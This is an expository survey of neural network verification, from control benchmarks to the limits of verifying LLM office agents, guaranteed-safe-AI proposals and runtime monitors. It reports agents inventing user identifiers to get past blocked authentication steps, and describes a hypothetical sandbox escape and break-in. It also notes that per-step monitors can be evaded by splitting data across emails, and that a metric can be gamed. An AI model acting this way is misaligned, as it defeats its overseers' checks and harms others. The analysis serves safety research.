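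Lujie Yang and colleagues applied neural network verification to Lyapunov functions in 2024, and later that year Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used branch and bound during training. Ladner and colleagues report that the quadrotor stability benchmark in VNN-COMP uses Shi's training method and that another small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled its 80 instances with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs apply to the learned dynamics, so transferring them to the original equations would require a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two.

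The cersyve benchmark, by Yujie Yang and colleagues, covers safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It provides a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each task. Each file combines a certificate with the controller, the dynamics and the safety limits. The verifier must check two inequalities, one for safety and one for forward invariance, over the entire bounded state space. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The even split suggests that fine-tuning repaired the certificates, although the published totals don't show which version failed.

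Checking the whole state space becomes computationally demanding as the number of variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for the twelve variables of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. A good verifier doesn't need a uniform grid, but it still has to cover the same space.

Someone also has to find a suitable certificate, and a counterexample to a certificate doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. With u = −1.5·x, the next position is −0.5·x, so the system converges to 0. But the set [−1, 0.2] is not forward invariant, because −1 moves to 0.5, which is outside the set. The larger set [−1, 1] is forward invariant.

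### A generative network in place of a camera

Many controllers receive camera images instead of exact positions and speeds. Verifying the closed loop requires a description of the images the camera could take in each state. Letting each pixel of one photograph vary within a fixed range doesn't provide that description, since moving the camera changes pixels all over the image.

Sydney Katz and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a generative network to produce an image of the taxiway from two state variables, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading error, and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs, which a verifier can analyse in a loop just like a controller that reads the state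 directly.

Ladner and colleagues report that the LinearizeNN benchmark uses this combined network, with both latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. It compares the steering output with a separate linear function in each of many small regions. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, 59 of them with a proof. Linear approximations with proven error limits make the full loop easier to analyze, because the dynamics tool no longer has to process the network.

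A proof about the combined network covers only the images that the generator produces from the allowed inputs. If the generator never learned to produce snow, a shadow or a vehicle on the taxiway, the proof doesn't apply to those conditions. The proof also assumes that the generated image matches the state. Another benchmark tests this assumption for a different generator by checking whether the distance that a second network estimates from the image agrees with the distance given to the generator. But the second network may make mistakes too, so the result doesn't establish how the generated images compare with those from a real camera.

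### Agents with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose later actions. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, so a verifier has to include the hidden state in the state of the loop.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify systems with one or more neural agents that have memory. The agents may see only part of their environment, and the environment may respond to an action in several ways. A specification must hold for all possible responses.

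Their specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to linear inequalities. "Always φ" requires φ to hold at every step, and "eventually φ" requires it to hold at some step. Combining them gives requirements such as

eventually always (−0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1),

meaning that the system comes within 0.1 of its target at some point and stays there.

If a specification covers a fixed number of steps, the verifier can write it as a finite combination of inequalities with "and" and "or". For piecewise linear systems, this problem is decidable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. They use three methods that settle some of them:

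- **Unrolling** checks all paths up to a chosen length, which is enough to find a violation of an "always" requirement.
- **Lasso search** looks for a path that returns to an earlier state. With u = −2·x, the position alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, which disproves the requirement above.
- **Inductive invariants** are sets that no step can leave, as with a barrier certificate.

A proof can also combine unrolling with invariants. For u = −0.5·x, every start in [−1, 1] ends up within 0.1 of the target after four steps, and the set [−0.1, 0.1] is forward invariant. Together these facts prove the requirement for all time. A verifier using the zonotope bounds from the first table would need nine steps instead of four.

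Hosseini and colleagues solved the resulting constraints by extending bound propagation to recurrent networks and combining it with integer programming. They tested the method in Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two standard sets of simulated environments for training agents. On specifications with a fixed number of steps, it was faster than earlier methods in every case, by up to a factor of ten. An earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio could prove that a single agent stays safe forever. The new one also supports several agents and nested requirements.

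### Use in aviation

Aviation authorities need evidence that a trained network meets its requirements and has no unintended functions. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods as a source of such evidence.

Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP that shows what these requirements can look like. Its three convolutional networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, using a series of sensor measurements. Airlines could use such estimates to schedule repairs, and pilots could see them during a flight. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of specifications:

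- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 input values change by between 5% and 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the right direction when an input shifts by between 5% and 20%.
- **If-then rules:** inputs in given ranges lead to an estimate in an expected range.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. This is an easier problem than verifying a flight controller, because each specification concerns only the estimate, not what happens after someone acts on it. The robustness and monotonicity specifications also apply only near selected test points. Such proofs could support an application for approval, but the manufacturer would still need other evidence that the estimates are accurate across the full range of operating conditions.

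## Why general-purpose agents remain out of reach

Suppose a company wants to verify an office assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads its user's email, searches the web, edits files and runs commands, often for hours without supervision. To verify it like the controllers in the previous section, a verifier would need the network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition, and a model of how its surroundings respond to each action. Each of these causes difficulties, and faster computers would remove only some of them.

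### The size of the model

Large models are hard to verify because of the computation required. A model's vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so it can receive only finitely many texts. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could check any property of a single run by trying every possible text. Real verifiers have to use bounds instead, and for GPT-2 these become too wide to be useful after several layers.

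An agent also runs its model many times, because a language model produces one token at a time and adds each one to its next input. An assistant that writes 100,000 tokens in an afternoon therefore runs a loop of 100,000 steps. The tools in ARCH-COMP couldn't verify the CartPole controller over 500 steps without shrinking the set of initial states.

Most systems choose each token at random from the probabilities that softmax produces, which in exact arithmetic are never zero. Under plain sampling, every text has some chance of appearing, so no model can satisfy the specification "the model never writes this command". A specification would have to limit the command's probability, or another program would have to block the command.

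### Inputs that no box describes

A general-purpose agent's inputs include emails, web pages and the output of other programs. A box of embeddings around one email doesn't describe the emails that the agent will receive. If the precondition allows every possible text, the postcondition must hold whatever the text says. "Never delete a file" is too strict, because the user may want to delete one. The useful requirement is "delete a file only if the user has asked for it", but whether a message amounts to such a request depends on its meaning, and more computing power wouldn't give us a formula for that.

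Some requirements should hold for every text, such as, perhaps, that the assistant never delete anything in the backup folder. A short program between the model and the file system can guarantee this by refusing such commands, without any analysis of the network. Verifying the network itself is worth the effort mainly when the right output depends on the input, and for text, nobody knows how to write the precondition in those cases.

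### No agreed formula for harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the person who receives it and the world around them, so defining harm directly requires a detailed model of both. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harmful.

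Substituting something measurable creates a different problem. "Users file fewer than five complaints a month" is a linear inequality, but an agent that plans well could satisfy it by making complaints harder to file. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. More computing power would not solve either problem.

### No trustworthy model of the surroundings

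Whether a network causes harm depends on what happens after it produces an output. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the environment, a verifier can only check relations between the network's inputs and outputs. A few equations are enough to model a cart balancing a pole, but a model for an AI office assistant would have to include websites, other companies' software and everyone who reads the assistant's emails.

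Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them, much as the VerticalCAS specification allows the pilot any permitted acceleration. This set is hard to choose. If it includes everything a person might do after reading an email, it includes some misuse of almost any message, so no useful assistant could be proved safe. But the proof doesn't cover any behaviour the set leaves out.

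Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had already raised this problem for self-driving cars in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They wrote that it may be impossible to list all the relevant variables in rush-hour traffic, and that a model that allows too many behaviours produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Computing power helps to analyse an existing model, but it doesn't provide the missing facts about people and their surroundings.

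### Models that change

A proof about a network covers one set of weights, so a company that fine-tunes or replaces its model has to run the verifier again. This is mainly a matter of computing time, and a proof that took an hour could be part of every release. But some specifications don't carry over to a new model either. The neural activation patterns that Geng and colleagues proposed refer to particular hidden neurons, which may respond to something else in a new network. Changing an agent's tools also changes the environment model, even if the weights stay the same.

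### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The 17 authors include Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, whose work on adversarial examples helped to start the field. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

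- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the options for each component. The weakest verifiers run informal tests, and only the top three of eleven levels give the strong guarantees the paper advocates. A sound neural network verifier would be near the top of this scale. World models range from trained black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics.

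The guarantee can also come from a verifier that checks each output, rather than the network, before anyone acts on it. Because this check works regardless of which model produced the output, it would reduce the problems of network size and frequent replacement. It still requires a world model and a definition of harm. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues add monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules takes over.

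*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that chips, drones and DNA synthesisers run only instructions that come with a proof that they meet a specification. This builds on proof-carrying code, proposed by George Necula in the 1990s, in which a program comes with such a proof and the computer checks it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so even an untrusted AI could supply the proofs.

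They expect neural networks to discover algorithms that other tools then convert into ordinary code. The powerful verified programs would generally be this code rather than the networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify easily. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated procedure converted a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. However, unlike addition, the work of an office assistant has no short, exact specification.

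### A break-in as a test case

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Suppose a developer tests its agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment, but they escape and break into another company's servers. A specification could try to rule this out at several levels.

At the level of the neural network, no known formula separates texts that lead to a break-in from those that belong to legitimate security work. A rule at the tool interface could allow connections only to listed addresses, but it would cover only actions that pass through that interface. The simplest specification is that no data may pass from the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents run, to an outside machine. This specification needs no definition of harm and still applies when the model changes, but a proof would have to cover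 the sandbox's actual software and settings.

The credentials rule would apply to the other company's servers and is easy to state, but by itself it would admit an agent that had stolen a valid password.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a mathematical proof applies only to a description of a system, while the danger comes from the physical system itself. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof could rule out design errors in that part, but not a faulty transistor, and it couldn't guarantee the landing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an artificial general intelligence will stay close to its original goal. He thinks this would be possible only for an imaginary design that needs far too much computing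 power to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the uncertainty of the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This formula also shows how accurate the model must be. An assistant that acts every ten seconds for five hours takes 1,800 steps. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is only about 17%. A guarantee of 99% requires an error probability of at most about one in 180,000 per step, and someone has to justify that bound for a model of websites and people.

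Their second reply is that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. The AI's predictions could also be accurate but in a form that people can't audit.

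Their third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, even if the resulting model is too crude to support a strong guarantee.

Biology is particularly difficult because proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest a more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to specify because the machine can compare each order with a list, but the proof doesn't cover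 dangerous sequences missing from that list.

Software has a similar limit. A proof can show that a program does what its author intended, but showing that it damages nothing else is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in another company's server. A full proof would need a model of every server the program could reach. Supporters of verification reply that engineers should prove the servers secure instead, and design new systems so that proofs are feasible. Precedents include seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind it as "gargantuan" and rely on AI to make such work fast and cheap.

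AI may well help with code and proofs, but it is less clear that it will help as much with specifications and world models, which depend on knowledge about people and biology that nobody has yet. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that a plan to build such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

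Someone who reaches a model over the internet also can't tell whether the proof they receive describes the system that is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that checks proofs itself, but the user then has to trust that the manufacturer built the hardware as described.

Both sides support proofs for well-defined software, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The critics currently have the stronger case on proofs about a general-purpose agent's physical and social effects, because nobody has produced the world model that such a proof needs.

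### The challenges of 2016 today

Seshia and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2016, before Reluplex, and listed five challenges. Progress since then has been uneven:

| Challenge | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Possible for small physical systems with known equations, but not for open surroundings with people in them |
| Writing the specification | VNN-LIB provides a standard format, but nobody can define most concepts in text or images with formulas |
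| Modelling systems that learn | Verifiers can bound some networks with millions of neurons, but a proof still covers only fixed weights |
| Faster computational engines | Bound propagation on GPUs and branch and bound have made some proofs thousands of times cheaper |
| Building systems that are correct by design | Certified training and jointly trained certificates work for fairly small networks |

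The largest gains are in computation, but the first two challenges remain the main obstacles for agents. Seshia and colleagues recommended avoiding part of the specification problem by specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of its learned component. For example, the rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't require a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. They also recommended finding assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. Much current work on agents follows the same approach.

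### From language to formal rules

Research on verifying agents usually checks a plan, meaning a sequence of actions such as tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for agents. Many of these rules are written in temporal logic, which can express, for example, that authentication must come before any access to customer data.

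Someone first has to translate the rule from ordinary language into a formula, and if the formula is wrong, the verifier can return a valid proof of the wrong property. Language models often make mistakes in this translation. The review cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, and results for temporal logic were higher, between 44.4% and 86.1% depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities.

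Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, use a language model to extract simple facts from an agent's log and to write rules about them. The solver Z3 then checks the rules. In their illustration, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and says that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The checks are:

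- total cost ≤ budget, which holds because 750 ≤ 800
- if there is a flight, hotel start ≥ arrival, which fails because 15 March is before 16 March

These rules are linear inequalities, like the specifications for networks, but they describe the agent's actions instead of its model's inputs. The second rule contains a translation error. The user asked for the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, so the condition should be an equality. As written, the rule allows a booking that starts on 18 March and leaves the traveller without a room for two nights.

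Across three benchmarks, the method improved accuracy by an average of 16.6% over language models that judge the logs directly. But the reference answers came from a majority vote of three frontier models, one of which, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main experiment. The results therefore measure agreement with other models, which may share the judge's mistakes.

### Checking plans before they run

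If developers fix an agent's workflow in advance, a verifier can treat it as a graph and check every path. AgentProof does this for workflows from four common development frameworks. Dantas and colleagues report that 27% of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined had structural defects, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof took less than a second to check graphs with up to 5,000 nodes.

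The office assistant has no such graph, because it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Other tools apply model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, to plans that a language model has already written. They handle plans with 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. The search is harder still when several agents work together. If the agents can't observe each other's internal state but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide in general whether a group of them can bring about a given outcome.

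### Runtime checks and unfinished tasks

A runtime monitor checks each action just before it happens, so it works without a complete plan. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that block, log or redirect an action. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by programming agents and took milliseconds per rule. ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule soon. In a test with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

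Most monitors check only one or a few steps ahead. If a rule limits each email to ten customer records, an agent could still send a thousand records in a hundred emails, and every email would pass. The monitor can keep a running total, but only if the rule's author anticipated that records could be split across emails.

Blocking actions can also prevent the agent from finishing its work. Tanmay Sah and colleagues studied this in 2026 on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated transactions with written policies. Their monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past authentication, and when those were blocked too, they kept trying others. The experiment used two fairly small open models, so limited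 ability may explain part of the low success rate.

Agent-C suggests a better way to enforce rules, which is to check a tool call while the model is still writing it and steer the model towards a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two experiments used different models and setups, so the difference in completion rates between them doesn't measure the benefit of offering alternatives.

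The evidence for these methods is still weak. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in the field and gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of them, including the ones about translation into PDDL and task completion. Only one person selected the studies for their review, and a later check found ten relevant papers that the search had missed.

Some of the failures have fairly simple remedies. A monitor could check every identifier an agent supplies against the company's records, which would catch invented ones without needing a definition of harm or a model of human behaviour. None of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed includes such a check.
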